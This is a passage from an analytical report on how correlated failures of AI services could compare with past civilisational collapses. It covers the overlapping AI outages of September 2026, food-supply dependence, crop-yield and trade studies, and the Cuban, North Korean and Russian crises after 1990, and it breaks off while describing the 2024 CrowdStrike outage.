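An invented example shows how much a shared cause matters. Suppose the world consists of ten regions, and each has a 10 per cent chance of a breakdown over the next twenty years. These figures are illustrative and do not estimate any real risk. If the regions fail independently, the chance that all ten fail is

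0.1^10 = 10^-10,

or one in ten billion.

Now suppose that 5 per cent of each region's risk comes from a single shared cause that would bring down all ten. Nuclear safety engineers call this share the beta factor. The chance of the shared cause is 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005, or one in 200. The chance that all ten regions fail is about the same, because ten separate failures at once are so unlikely that they add almost nothing. The shared cause makes a worldwide failure fifty million times more likely, although each region's own risk is unchanged.

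| Share of each region's risk that comes from the shared cause | Chance that all ten regions fail | Chance that at least one region fails |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10 billion | 65% |
| 1% | 1 in 1,000 | 65% |
| 5% | 1 in 200 | 64% |
| 20% | 1 in 50 | 58% |
| All of it | 1 in 10 | 10% |

As the shared part of the risk grows, failures become rarer and larger, which is the pattern Davies describes. Experience also becomes a worse guide, because long periods can pass without a failure. In the last row, this happens over the full twenty years nine times out of ten, and people could easily take it as proof of safety. Cascades, which the table leaves out, would make a total failure even more likely, because each region that failed would put the others at greater risk.

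### Shared suppliers and shared mistakes

Nobody knows the beta factor for real AI systems, but market shares give a rough indication. Synergy Research Group estimated in 2025 that Amazon, Microsoft and Google together received more than 60 per cent of world spending on cloud infrastructure.

Competing AI developers also rent from the same companies, and sometimes from each other. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rents a data centre in Memphis called Colossus 1 from SpaceX, whose AI business makes the rival model Grok. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) gives the price as $1.25 billion a month. According to ITPro's *AI is increasingly becoming operational infrastructure rather than a productivity add on*, the deal covers all of the site's computing capacity, and Anthropic also relies on Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Broadcom. A customer who pays for both Claude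 and Grok in case one fails may unknowingly depend on SpaceX for both.

Market share can overstate or understate how far a failure would spread. Two AI services may rent servers from Amazon in different countries and never fail together. A piece of free software that every provider uses has no market share, yet a fault in it could stop them all.

Kim, Garg and colleagues measured shared mistakes more directly in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), comparing more than 350 models on two public collections of test results and on a task screening job applicants' CVs. In one collection, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. If a question has three wrong answers, two models that picked among them at random would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company tended to make similar mistakes. So did the larger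 and more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

These results suggest that buying from two suppliers protects a customer better against an outage than against an error. However, they do not give a beta factor, and a shared wrong answer in a test is very different from a failed water supply.

### The outages of 3 September 2026

On 3 September 2026, several of the world's most widely used AI services failed within a few hours of one another. The times below are in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), four hours ahead of New York. They come from company notices and press reports, which sometimes differ by a few minutes.

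| Service | Trouble began | Trouble ended | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude (Anthropic) | About 13:23 | 16:16 | An infrastructure issue |
| Grok (SpaceXAI) | About 13:30 | 17:07 | An outage at its Memphis computing centre |
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | 14:43 | Routing fixed at 15:17; all errors over by about 16:55 | A routing error |
| Gemini (Google) | About 14:45, from users' reports | About 15:15 | None; Google acknowledged no incident |

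The Claude failure affected the website, the coding tool Claude Code and the API, through which other companies' software uses the models. Grok's failure lasted longest, at three hours and 37 minutes. Ticong (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, compared the companies' records and found that ChatGPT, Claude and Grok were all affected at the same time for 93 minutes. This matches the time between the start of ChatGPT's trouble and the end of Claude's.

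All three were probably unusable at the same time for less than that. OpenAI fixed its routing error after 34 minutes, and Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) describes the later ChatGPT errors as a separate period. Many requests still got through. Anthropic reported higher error rates, and OpenAI said only some users had lost access.

The evidence for a fourth outage, at Gemini, is weaker. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* notes that Google's record of cloud incidents listed none for Gemini that day. The Gemini times in the table come from *Trenutek, ko so obstali ChatGPT, Claude, Grok in Gemini* (2026), an article in the Slovenian computer magazine Monitor, and almost exactly match the period of OpenAI's routing error. People who had lost ChatGPT may have crowded onto Gemini and slowed it down. That would be a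 small cascade, but nobody has published evidence for it.

More than 43,000 people reported problems with ChatGPT to Downdetector, a site that collects complaints about online services (Kapoor, 2026, *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok down for several users globally*). Duke University's computing office did not declare the OpenAI problem resolved on its status page until 18:33 UTC (Duke OIT, 2026, *AI*). Programmers lost access to Claude Code and OpenAI's equivalent, Codex. A business that used ChatGPT as its backup for Claude had trouble with both for part of the day. Even a working alternative would not have helped everyone, as Ticong points out, because software tied to one company's API cannot switch to another unless somebody has prepared it to.

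Press accounts describe people who could not reach chatbots and coding tools, but not failures of water, power or food supplies. Monitor remarked that the world had not stopped, although Slovenes had to write their own code and proofread their own texts.

Nobody has established a shared cause for the three failures. A common cause is plausible for two of them, Claude and Grok, which failed within minutes of each other. SpaceXAI apologised to its "impacted compute partners", and Anthropic is one of its customers in Memphis. However, Anthropic never said where its infrastructure issue arose, and it has other suppliers. Constantin reports that SpaceX leased out Colossus 1 after struggling to connect it to its other data centres, so the two models may not run in the same building. There is no evidence of a cause common to all three failures. OpenAI blamed its own routing. Cloudflare, which carries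 traffic for many websites, denied any significant disruption, and CircleID found no sign of a major incident at Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud services.

The three outages may have coincided by chance, since outages are frequent. Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, called them common but said it was unusual for all three services to go down at once. Claude had already had a major outage on 23 June, according to the OECD's *Major Outage Disrupts Anthropic's Claude AI Services* (2026). The likelihood of a triple failure depends on how often each service fails. If each had one three-hour outage a week, independently and at random, all three would be down together about once in 20 years. With one outage a month each, it would happen about once in 1,600 years. These outage rates are invented, and real outages probably cluster in working hours, when traffic is heavy and engineers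 are changing settings, so overlaps should be more common than these estimates suggest. If the Memphis fault stopped both Claude and Grok, only the timing of OpenAI's outage would have to be a coincidence.

When a customer's main service and backup both stop, the cause matters mainly afterwards, when the customer has to decide whether a third supplier would have helped.

### Who would still be outside

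The three companies restored service within four hours, which is strong evidence against calling 3 September a near-collapse. They could recover quickly because they still had their staff and equipment and could reach them. The episode therefore shows how widely a failure can spread, but provides little evidence of how long a more destructive one would last.

None of the services that failed was Chinese. China has its own AI developers and cloud companies, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers its services there. An outage at American companies would not affect most Chinese users. China could act as an outside society if its government saw an advantage in doing so.

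The separation is only partial. Developers in both countries use the same published research and much of the same internet text, and companies outside China build products on Chinese models. Kim and colleagues found similar mistakes in models from different companies, so models in both countries might well share a flaw, even though an outage in one country would not spread to the other.

Open-weight models could create outsiders on a smaller scale. Their developers publish them, and anyone with suitable computers can run a copy. A hospital that ran its own copy would have had no interruption on 3 September, but it would have needed the machines, staff and software connections beforehand. Ticong suggests taking the main model out of a piece of work to test whether employees can finish the task with the backup, without asking for new access or waiting for engineers. A local copy protects against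 an outage or a withdrawal of service, but not against a flaw in the model itself, since every copy has the same flaw.

Some places could manage for a while with little outside help. New Zealand produces far more food than its people eat, but it has imported all its refined fuel since its only refinery closed in 2022, so its tractors and lorries depend on ships. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that human populations are widely dispersed and live in different circumstances, so even an unprecedented global disaster would not automatically kill everyone. This is a good argument against extinction, but it does not show that the places that survived could feed or re-equip the rest of the world.

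If the breakdown were a gradual loss of human skills, the most useful outside help might come from countries that had adopted AI late. Their clerks, dispatchers and programmers would still know how to work without it and could teach others. If adoption had spread everywhere at a similar pace, there would be few such countries, and their few teachers would have to train people in many countries at once.

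## Comparing subsistence: whether people can feed themselves

Subsistence means producing enough food for one's own household without distant supplies. Most premodern families farmed, so when a palace burned or a tax system failed, they could keep planting and harvesting unless someone drove them off or took their grain. Some may have eaten better once they stopped paying taxes. Most people today buy their food, often from far away, so a similar loss of organisation could leave them with nothing to eat. The ability to feed oneself is probably the largest difference between past collapses and a modern breakdown, and most of that difference predates AI.

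### Farming shares then and now

Historians estimate ancient farming populations indirectly, by working out how many people lived in towns and treating most of the others as farmers. In *City Sizes and Urbanization in the Roman Empire*, Wilson (2011) used the measured area of Roman towns and plausible population densities to estimate how many people lived in centres of 5,000 or more in the mid-second century AD. *Analyzing Urbanism and Agrarian Change in the Roman Empire* gives the total as about seven million, which is 7 to 12 per cent of an empire estimated at 60 to 100 million people. A more recent estimate, which also allows for unmeasured towns, puts the urban share at about a fifth.

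The evidence for Europe in 1500 is somewhat better. Allen (2000), in *Economic structure and agricultural productivity in Europe, 1300-1800*, subtracted the population of towns with at least 5,000 people from each country's total and assumed that 80 per cent of the remainder lived by farming. The other rural people had occupations such as servant, miller, innkeeper or carter. No census confirms the 80 per cent, but Allen gives two reasons for accepting it. It implies that about three quarters of all people farmed, which was typical of poor countries in the early twentieth century. It is also close to the figure for the Dutch countryside around 1800, excluding rural manufacturers.

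| Population | Share in places of 5,000 or more | Share living by farming |
|---|---|---|
| Roman Empire, second century AD | 7–12%, or about 20% on the higher estimate | Roughly 64–74% |
| England, 1500 | 7% | 74% |
| France, 1500 | 9% | 73% |
| Italy, 1500 | 22% | 62% |
| Netherlands, 1500 | 29% | 57% |
| World, 2023–2025 | 81% | 26% of workers |

The Roman farming share in the table comes from applying Allen's 80 per cent to the Roman town estimates, so it is only approximate. Large Asian societies were no more urban than Europe. *The Nineteenth-Century Urbanization Transition in the First World* puts the share of people living in cities at 6 to 7.5 per cent in China in the early nineteenth century and 11 to 14 per cent in Japan in 1700.

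The modern figures come from the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs (UN DESA), whose *World Urbanization Prospects 2025* (2025) reports that 45 per cent of the world's 8.2 billion people live in cities, 36 per cent in towns and 19 per cent in rural areas. A city in these statistics has at least 50,000 inhabitants. A town has at least 5,000, with at least 300 people per square kilometre, according to SunStar's *Nearly half of global population live in cities*. Cities and towns together make up the 81 per cent in the table, a figure based on nearly the same threshold as the historical estimates.

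Only 58 per cent of the world's population is urban by each country's own definition, because many places that the UN method counts as towns are officially villages, especially in South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa. The choice of threshold also affects estimates for the past, since a settlement of 3,500 weavers is urban if the threshold is 2,000 people and rural if it is 5,000. Our World in Data reports that researchers at New York University's Marron Institute objected to earlier estimates made by the new method because they seemed too high for the number of people working in agriculture.

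Farm employment is a more direct measure. *Employment indicators 2000–2023 (July 2025 update)* (2025), from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), puts the number of people working in agriculture, forestry and fishing in 2023 at 916 million, or 26.1 per cent of all workers. The share was 46 per cent in Africa and 5 per cent in Europe. The global share is higher than the 19 per cent of people who live in rural areas, so many farmers must live in places the UN method classifies as towns. In a few countries most workers still farm. FAO's *Employment indicators 2000–2021* (2023) gives 85.9 per cent for Burundi and more than 70 per cent for Madagascar, Burkina Faso, Niger and Mozambique.

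Whichever definition is used, the farming share has fallen from well over half to about a quarter, and to a twentieth in Europe. Even these figures overstate how many people could feed themselves, because a farm job no longer guarantees a supply of food. A farmer in Iowa who grows maize and soybeans for animal feed buys groceries like everyone else, and needs diesel, fertiliser and new seed to plant the next crop. Roman and medieval farmers usually ate from the same fields they farmed to pay the rent, and saved seed from the harvest.

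Premodern cities could not feed themselves either. Rome depended on grain shipped from Egypt and North Africa. It had several hundred thousand people at the start of the fifth century and lost its African supply after the Vandals took Carthage in 439. By the middle of the sixth century it probably had fewer than 100,000. War and disease contributed, but many people must also have moved away. When only a tenth of a population is urban, there are nine country people to take in each town dweller. Today there are more than four people in towns and cities for each person in the countryside.

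### How an AI failure could reach food

An AI failure would not kill crops, so it could cause hunger only by stopping something people need to grow, move or buy food. It would affect ordering, payment and transport within days. A failure that also stopped the power supply would do more damage. A loss of farm inputs such as fertiliser would not affect the food supply until the next harvest.

Ordering is the part of the food chain that relies most on AI. A large supermarket sells tens of thousands of products, and most big chains use machine-learning software to forecast the sales of each one and place the orders. If the forecasts stopped, staff could count what was on the shelves and phone the depot, or repeat last week's order. Since people eat much the same food from week to week, a repeated order would be good enough for bread, rice and milk, though shops would waste more fresh food and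 run short of some items.

In June 2025, United Natural Foods, one of the largest grocery wholesalers in the United States and the main supplier of Whole Foods, shut down its systems after a cyberattack. Staff processed some orders by hand, shelves emptied in places, and the company took about three weeks to restore electronic ordering. Shoppers could buy food elsewhere because other wholesalers were still operating. If the failure had been in forecasting software that all the wholesalers used, shoppers might not have had that option.

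In payments, AI mostly checks for fraud. When a customer taps a card, a model estimates how likely the purchase is to be fraudulent, while older software moves the money. Without the model, a bank could fall back on fixed rules, such as refusing unusually large purchases. Card networks can also approve payments on behalf of a bank whose system is down. Both fallbacks would let through more fraud, but a bank could accept that for a few weeks.

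In July 2021 the Swedish grocery chain Coop closed most of its roughly 800 shops because an attack on a software supplier had disabled the tills. The food was on the shelves, but the shops could not sell it. A wider payment failure would be more serious. Staff can take cash and write receipts by hand, but many people in Sweden carry no cash. The Swedish central bank later set a target for shops selling essentials to accept cards offline by July 2026.

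Lorries still have human drivers almost everywhere. The American company Aurora began hauling freight without drivers in Texas in 2025, but driverless lorries carry a tiny share of the world's food. AI is more commonly used for planning, such as choosing routes, deciding how to fill lorries and assigning loads. Dispatchers did this with maps and telephones until recently, and experienced drivers know their regular routes. Some automated warehouses would be harder to run by hand. In those built by the British company Ocado, robots travel across the top of a dense stack of crates, with no aisles for people to walk down. If the robots stopped, people couldn't reach the food inside without restarting them or dismantling part of the stack.

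Electricity matters more than any of these, because refrigerators, mills, fuel pumps and water pumps all need it. Grid operators use machine learning to forecast demand and the output of wind and solar farms. Without it they could use older forecasting methods, keep more power stations in reserve and, if necessary, cut off districts in turn. Power companies have also had to work without their control systems. In December 2015 attackers took over the computers that operated the grid in parts of Ukraine and cut off about 225,000 customers. Engineers drove to the substations, closed the switches by hand and restored supply within about six hours. They could do this because the equipment still allowed manual operation and the staff knew how to do it.

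The last link in the food supply is farm inputs such as fertiliser and fuel. Fertiliser factories and oil refineries run mainly on conventional control systems supervised by human operators, who use AI to save energy or predict when a part will fail. On many large farms, satellite guidance steers the tractors. When a solar storm disturbed the satellite signals in May 2024, some farmers in the American Midwest stopped planting until the signals recovered. Drivers can usually steer by eye instead, though the rows are less even. A long interruption in fertiliser deliveries would do far more harm than a loss of guidance, but shoppers would not see the effects until after the next harvest.

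AI is therefore used most for the work that is easiest to do another way. In 2026, a failure that stopped only AI systems would probably cause waste, queues, gaps on the shelves and serious problems in a few places, but not a general famine. The danger would be much greater if the failure also stopped the power supply, or if companies had already lost the dispatchers, engineers and buyers who could do the work by hand. This judgement is based on separate incidents that each affected one company or one link in the supply chain.

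### Crop yields without industry

The most detailed studies of the later links assume a much worse event. *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, 2023) estimates how far harvests would fall if electricity failed worldwide and industry stopped. The causes it considers are solar storms, nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, coordinated cyberattacks and an extreme pandemic. Any of these could cause a shortage of equipment or workers that lasts a long time. A large transformer, for example, takes 12 to 24 months to make.

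They divided the world's farmland into a fine grid and collected data on current yields of wheat, maize, rice and soybeans, which together supply 57 per cent of the calories people eat. They then fitted a statistical model relating each crop's yield to nitrogen, pesticides, irrigation and machinery, accounting for climate and soil. Finally, they used the model to calculate yields with reduced inputs.

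In the first year, farmers would still have enough diesel for their machines, but only about a tenth of the usual fertiliser and pesticides, and no electric irrigation pumps. From the second year, they would have no machines, manufactured fertiliser or pesticides. Cattle would pull the ploughs and provide the only manure.

| Crop | Fall in yield, first year | Fall in yield, later years |
|---|---|---|
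| Wheat | 37% | 48% |
| Maize | 30% | 48% |
| Rice | 32% | 35% |
| Soybeans | 15% | 42% |

The losses are largest where farming is most industrial. In later years, yields fall by nearly half in North America and by up to three quarters in parts of Central Europe. African yields fall by only about a quarter, because many farmers there already use few industrial inputs.

Moersdorf and colleagues think the real losses would be larger. They had no worldwide data on seed supplies, crop varieties or farmers' knowledge, and an earlier estimate based on preindustrial yields put the fall at 60 per cent. Their method also tends to understate losses because it relies on comparisons between different places today. The model predicts that a German wheat field without fertiliser will perform like a field elsewhere that never had any. But farmers there grow varieties that suit poor soil and know how to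 manage them, while the German farmer would have neither the seed nor the experience. Some of the model's detailed estimates are also doubtful, such as a rise of more than 10 per cent in rice yields if farmers used no pesticides, which the researchers suspect comes from a flaw in the data.

On the other hand, people would not necessarily lose half their food. Farmers now feed much of the maize and soybean crop to animals, and people could eat it instead. The study also assumes that transport keeps working well enough to bring inputs to farms and food to consumers, so it leaves out disruption to the parts of the supply chain where AI is most used.

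### Lost imports

Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues (2025), in *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes*, took the later-year losses from this study and traced their effect on trade in the same four crops. Two researchers worked on both papers, so the second extends the first and is not an independent check. The trade model is a network of countries linked by the amount each sold to the others in 2022. In the model, if a country's yield falls by 30 per cent, all its exports fall by 30 per cent, and no country finds new suppliers.

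Most countries lose between 25 and 50 per cent of their food imports in this model. The usual loss is 20 to 30 per cent for wheat and rice and 20 to 40 per cent for soybeans, though some African and European countries lose 40 to 60 per cent of their wheat imports. In a nuclear war that darkened the sky and cut wheat yields by a similar amount, most countries would lose at least half their imports. Infrastructure loss spreads the harm more evenly because nearly every exporter relies on fertiliser and fuel.

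These percentages apply only to imports. A country that buys half its grain abroad and loses 40 per cent of those imports has a fifth less grain than normal, before counting any fall in its own harvest.

Jehn and colleagues describe their result as the minimum to expect, because they leave out export bans and the loss of transport. Suppose a country harvests 100 tonnes of wheat, eats 70 and exports 30. If its harvest falls by 44 per cent to 56 tonnes, in the model it still exports about 17 tonnes and keeps 39. A real government would be under great pressure to keep all 56, since even that is less than its people used to eat. If it did, its customers would get nothing.

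Neither study models a loss of AI. In *It's time to consider Global Catastrophic Food Failures*, Wescombe, García Martínez and colleagues (2025) list AI among the possible causes of a sudden shock to the food supply, along with war, volcanoes and pandemics. The mechanisms they describe are volcanic and nuclear winters, extreme weather in several farming regions at once, a collapse of Atlantic ocean currents, and disruption of trade and farm inputs. They estimate that this disruption of trade and inputs could reduce staple crops by up to 40 per cent. An AI failure would have to affect food supply in this way, and it would leave the fields, factories and lorries undamaged. The yield and trade models are best read as estimates of how bad things could get if an AI failure brought down electricity and industry for more than a year.

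### Feeding a city from the land around it

If distant supplies stopped, a city might try to grow its own food. Boyd and Wilson (2025), in *Resilience to abrupt global catastrophic risks disrupting trade*, calculated how much land that would take for Palmerston North, New Zealand, a city of 91,800 people, close to the median size for cities worldwide. They used satellite images to measure the lawns and open ground around 96 randomly chosen houses and the open land in a sample of parks, school grounds and sports fields. They then scaled up the results and estimated that the city had 7.3 square kilometres of land that could grow food.

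They then looked for the crop that would feed the most people per square metre, counting only energy and protein. In gardens and parks, this was peas, which would take 292 square metres per person. If residents planted three quarters of the available ground, they could feed 18,751 people, or 20 per cent of the population. Potatoes grown with farm machinery outside the city would take only 156 square metres per person, so 1,140 hectares could feed everyone else. Another 110 hectares of oilseed rape would fuel the machinery. If farmers grew wheat and carrots instead, with sugar beet and spinach in the city, they would need 1,716 hectares.

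This is encouraging for a small city surrounded by good farmland. According to UN DESA, 81 per cent of the world's 12,000 cities have fewer than 250,000 people, but 33 have at least ten million. The next step is to repeat the calculation for one of those 33.

At 156 square metres each, one hectare (10,000 square metres) feeds about 64 people. Ten million people therefore need about 156,000 hectares, or 1,560 square kilometres. If all that land formed a disc, its radius would be

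√(1,560 / π) ≈ 22 km.

If yields halved, roughly the loss Moersdorf and colleagues predict for the worst-hit crops, the area would double and the radius would grow to about 31.5 km. These distances are surprisingly short, which suggests that many cities would have enough land nearby and that feeding people from it would be difficult for other reasons.

The calculation leaves out the city in the middle of the disc and treats all the surrounding land as good farmland. If only a quarter of that land were suitable, the radius would double to about 45 km, and if yields were also halved, it would grow to 63 km. Some cities would have much more trouble, such as Jakarta, which has nearly 42 million people and the sea on one side. Its half-disc would reach about 65 km inland, and potatoes grow poorly in its hot lowlands. The suitable land also has owners, and people already eat the crops it grows.

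Fuel is a smaller problem than it may appear. Boyd and Wilson allow 118 litres of diesel per hectare of potatoes, or about 18 million litres for a city of ten million. About 15,000 hectares of oilseed rape could supply that, provided the city had a refinery to process it. But the diesel figure excludes transport because they assume the fields are within walking distance, which would not be true for a city this size. A person living on potatoes alone would need nearly 3 kg a day to get enough energy, so the city would need about 27,000 tonnes a day, or some 1,350 lorry loads.

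Seed would be harder to find. Farmers plant two to three tonnes of seed potatoes per hectare, so the first crop would need between 300,000 and 500,000 tonnes, which hungry people would be tempted to eat. Saving maize for seed would also be a problem, because most maize farmers in rich countries buy new hybrid seed every year, and seed saved from a hybrid crop yields less.

Skill makes a large difference to what a garden produces. Boyd and Wilson's main estimate is that feeding one person takes 292 square metres of peas. For comparison, they used the records of a pair of experienced growers, who could feed a person from 113 square metres of peas and Jerusalem artichokes. Few city people have that experience. In Britain, the supply of allotments, small plots that residents rent to grow vegetables, has fallen to 16 per cent of its 1950s level.

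Boyd and Wilson also assume working electricity, piped water, enough public order to stop people stealing crops, and present-day yields, which depend on fertiliser and pesticides. A city that had lost its AI systems but kept all these might manage the change. But it would probably still have working farms and lorries too, so it would have little reason to grow food in its parks.

Time is the hardest requirement to meet. Potatoes take three to five months to grow, and farmers in temperate climates plant them in spring. If supplies failed in September, the first local harvest would be nearly a year away.

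### Food already in store

Until the harvest, people would have to live on stored food. Moersdorf and colleagues cite an estimate that global reserves would last four to seven months. This is an average, and some countries store far more than others.

The United States is unusually well supplied with food. Richards (2025), in *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture*, calculated how long the country could live on its stocks if every crop died overnight. They would last 21 to 22 months in September, just before the main harvest, and almost 70 months in December, just after it. These figures assume 2,100 calories a day per person, much less waste, and no crops used for animals or fuel. Most of the food would be maize and soybeans, and very little would be ordinary groceries. Stored meat, milk and eggs would add less than a month, and slaughtering all the livestock would add about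 a month and a half.

In Richards's scenario, agriculture fails while industry, transport and government continue to work, which is almost the reverse of an AI breakdown. In an AI breakdown, the grain would be safe in silos, but somebody would have to find it, mill it, pay for it and bring it to the cities. A country could have a two-year supply of maize in its farming regions while the shops in its largest cities ran out in a week. National stocks give a country time to replace lost harvests, but people in the cities would have to live on local stocks until distribution was repaired.

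### Cuba, North Korea and Russia

Three industrial societies lost much of their farm supplies when the Soviet Union and its trading bloc broke up around 1990. All three had large urban populations and farms that needed machinery, fuel and fertiliser, though none depended on AI.

Cuba had done about four fifths of its trade with the Soviet bloc, selling sugar at favourable prices and buying oil, fertiliser and food. When that trade ended, tractors stood idle and the economy shrank by about a third. Average food intake fell from about 2,900 calories a day to about 1,900 in 1993. Adults lost around 5 kg on average, and an epidemic of nerve damage linked to poor nutrition affected more than 50,000 people. Deaths rose among older people, but there was no mass starvation.

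Cuba's government already had a rationing system, which spread the shortage across the population. Every household collected basic foods at a fixed shop, where staff recorded them in a paper booklet. Farmers went back to oxen, and the state broke up many of its large farms and in 1994 let growers sell surplus food at markets. People in cities grew vegetables on vacant land, often in raised beds. Most of the calories came from rationed rice, beans and sugar, although admirers of the gardens sometimes describe them as the reason Cuba survived. The country also kept importing food, paid for partly with money from tourists and relatives abroad, and China supplied bicycles to replace buses.

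In North Korea the same shock contributed to a famine. The country's farms relied heavily on fertiliser and electric irrigation pumps, and its imports from Russia had fallen by about 90 per cent by 1993. China then cut its grain sales, and floods in 1995 destroyed crops and stored grain. The state distribution system, which fed most city people, broke down, and the industrial cities of the north-east were among the worst affected. Estimates of the death toll range from about 240,000 to more than three million, and many researchers favour a figure between 600,000 and one million, or 3 to 5 per cent of the population.

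Foreign governments and the UN's World Food Programme sent aid after North Korea appealed for it in 1995, and at its peak the aid fed perhaps a third of the population. But much of it came late, and the North Korean government cut its own purchases of food abroad as the aid arrived. It also restricted travel, which made it harder for people to look for food. Many survived by trading in illegal markets, farming hillside plots or crossing into China.

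Russia had more household food production to fall back on than the other two. The Soviet state had allowed households to farm small plots, which covered about 3 per cent of the farmland and produced about a quarter of farm output by value. After 1991, fertiliser use on Russian farms fell by more than four fifths and the number of cattle roughly halved. Families grew more of their own food, and by the late 1990s household plots accounted for more than half of farm output and about 90 per cent of potatoes. Life expectancy fell in the 1990s, by about six years for men, but the main causes were heart disease, alcohol and violence, not hunger.

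These figures make the plots look more independent than they were. Families often got animal feed, seed and the use of a tractor from the neighbouring collective farm, sometimes without permission. Russia also kept importing food and received aid from the United States and Europe. But millions of families already had land, tools and seed potatoes when the shops emptied, and they had grown food on the same plots for years. If a city handed out land only after its supplies had failed, its residents would have to wait for tools and seed, and they would need time to gain the same experience.

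The comparison suggests that loss of inputs alone does not determine how many people die. Cuba and North Korea both lost their main supplier within a few years. Cuba's distribution system kept working, while North Korea's failed. Floods and the government's choices made North Korea's shortage worse. Cuba's ration booklet is a useful precedent for an AI breakdown because it let people get food without electronic payments, forecasts or even much money. Most rich countries no longer have anything like it.

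All three countries could also buy food or receive aid from abroad. Their losses developed over months or years, and people had at least one planting season to adapt. A sudden, worldwide breakdown would remove these advantages, so its outcome would probably be worse than Cuba's or Russia's.

### Trade, wealth and the decline of famine

However, people who grew their own food starved much more often than people who buy it. A family that lives on one valley's harvest can die when it fails. Since about 1970, famines have killed far fewer people than in the first seventy years of the twentieth century, although the world's population has more than doubled. Railways, trade, higher incomes and food aid contributed to this decline, as did better government in many countries. When Russia's invasion disrupted Ukrainian grain exports in 2022, prices rose steeply, but countries that could pay found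 other sellers.

The objection is correct for local failures, when ships can bring food from elsewhere. Growing their own food did not guarantee that premodern farmers would have enough to eat.

Trade protects people by combining the harvests of many places, as long as most of them do not fail together. Jehn and colleagues found that the trade network weakened slowly when they removed countries at random, but when they removed the largest exporters first, it fell apart after losing between 10 and 20 per cent of these key countries. Famine deaths have fallen since 1970, but the large exporters never stopped selling at the same time during that period, so the decline cannot show what would happen if they did.

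Wealth also protects people by allowing them to outbid others. The economist Amartya Sen argued in 1981 that many famines happen when food is available but some people can no longer afford it. In his account of the 1943 Bengal famine, the harvest was not exceptionally poor, but prices rose much faster than the wages of rural labourers. Between two and three million people died. A rich country could get through a moderate world shortage by outbidding poorer importers. Sen's argument also applies within a rich city whose payment systems have failed. Until those systems were restored, people with money in the bank would be unable to use it and would be in much the same position as people who had none.

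Rich societies do have one protection that premodern farmers lacked when a harvest failed. They grow far more plant food than they eat directly, because much of it goes to animals and fuel. Richards estimates how long that surplus could last in the United States if people ate it themselves. But most of the surplus is in a few exporting countries, and a government relying on it would need a way to distribute it to people who could not pay.

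## Comparing speed: centuries, days and the time needed to adapt

Cuba and Russia had at least one planting season to adjust to the loss of Soviet trade. Most people in premodern collapses had much longer, whereas a software fault can stop a service in dozens of countries within minutes. A slow loss gives people time to find other ways to meet their needs, so a comparison of speed also has to consider how long that takes.

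### How long past collapses took

Collapses that ended a civilisation typically lasted at least seventy years and often as long as two centuries, according to Davies. He thinks "decomposition" would be a better word, because "collapse" suggests a single sudden event. The three cases in this report mostly fit his range, although their lengths depend on which events historians choose as the start and end.

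| Case | Approximate dates | Length | A faster episode within it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late Bronze Age states | 1200–1150 BC for most palaces and capitals; to about 1050 BC for the fall in Greek settlement | 50–150 years | Attackers burned Ugarit, a trading city on the Syrian coast, around 1185 BC |
| Western Roman Empire | AD 406–476 | 70 years | Britain lost its Roman officials and its supply of new coins within about ten years |
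| Classic Maya kingdoms | AD 750–1050 | 300 years | Attackers burned the centre of Aguateca around 810, and its leading families fled, leaving pots and tools on the floors |

The Roman dates begin when Vandals and other groups crossed the Rhine. Counting from the Goths' crossing of the Danube in 376 would give a full century. The Maya figure exceeds Davies's range because it covers dozens of kingdoms that fell at different times.

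Slow collapses could also be fairly mild. The Aeon essay puts the increase in the Maya death rate at only 10 to 15 per cent, though any such figure must be very rough because the Maya left no records of deaths.

### Sudden events in a coarse record

Some of this apparent slowness may come from how archaeologists date ruins. They often rely on pottery styles, which can stay in use for decades, or on radiocarbon dating, which measures how much of a slightly radioactive form of carbon remains in old wood or seeds. Radiocarbon dating gives a range, which for these periods often spans fifty to a hundred years.

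Suppose raiders burned ten towns in a single summer, and the date for each town has a standard error of 40 years. For ten random draws from a bell curve, the average gap between the lowest and the highest is 3.08 standard errors. The earliest and latest dates would therefore be about

3.08 × 40 ≈ 123 years

apart. Anyone who took the dates at face value would see a century of decline. The tree-ring researcher Mike Baillie called this error "smear". He also described the opposite error, "suck-in", in which historians who know one date precisely attach other fires and abandonments to it.

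Better evidence sometimes reveals a sudden episode. The last king of Ugarit complains on clay tablets found there that enemy ships have burned his towns while his own troops and fleet are away. In 2023 Sturt Manning and colleagues used juniper tree rings from central Anatolia to date a severe drought to about 1198–1196 BC, around the time the Hittites left their capital. Three dry years in a row could empty granaries that held enough grain to get through one.

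A region could therefore take fifty years to collapse while a family in Ugarit lost its city in days. The long durations describe how the damage spread, so they are weak evidence of how much warning each place had.

In a few premodern cases, even a whole state collapsed quickly. Davies's main example of a sudden shock from outside is the European conquest of the Americas. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519, and the Aztec capital fell in August 1521, after smallpox had killed many of its defenders. Davies adds that smallpox and measles destroyed the Mississippian societies of North America long before Europeans reached them. This is doubtful as a general claim, because a Spanish expedition found many Mississippian towns still thriving around 1540.

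The conquest shows that a complex state could fall within three years when it met a danger nobody had prepared for. It is a poor guide to how people would cope with an AI failure, because the epidemics killed many people who knew how to run things, while an AI failure would leave such people alive, at least at first.

### Four failures from 2024 to 2026

On 19 July 2024 the American security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed Windows computers running its software. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by Microsoft's estimate it had already disabled about 8.5 million machines, including many in airlines, hospitals and banks. Most crashed again whenever they restarted, so they could not download the correction, and technicians had to delete the faulty file from many of them by hand. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days because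 its crew-scheduling system could not catch up.

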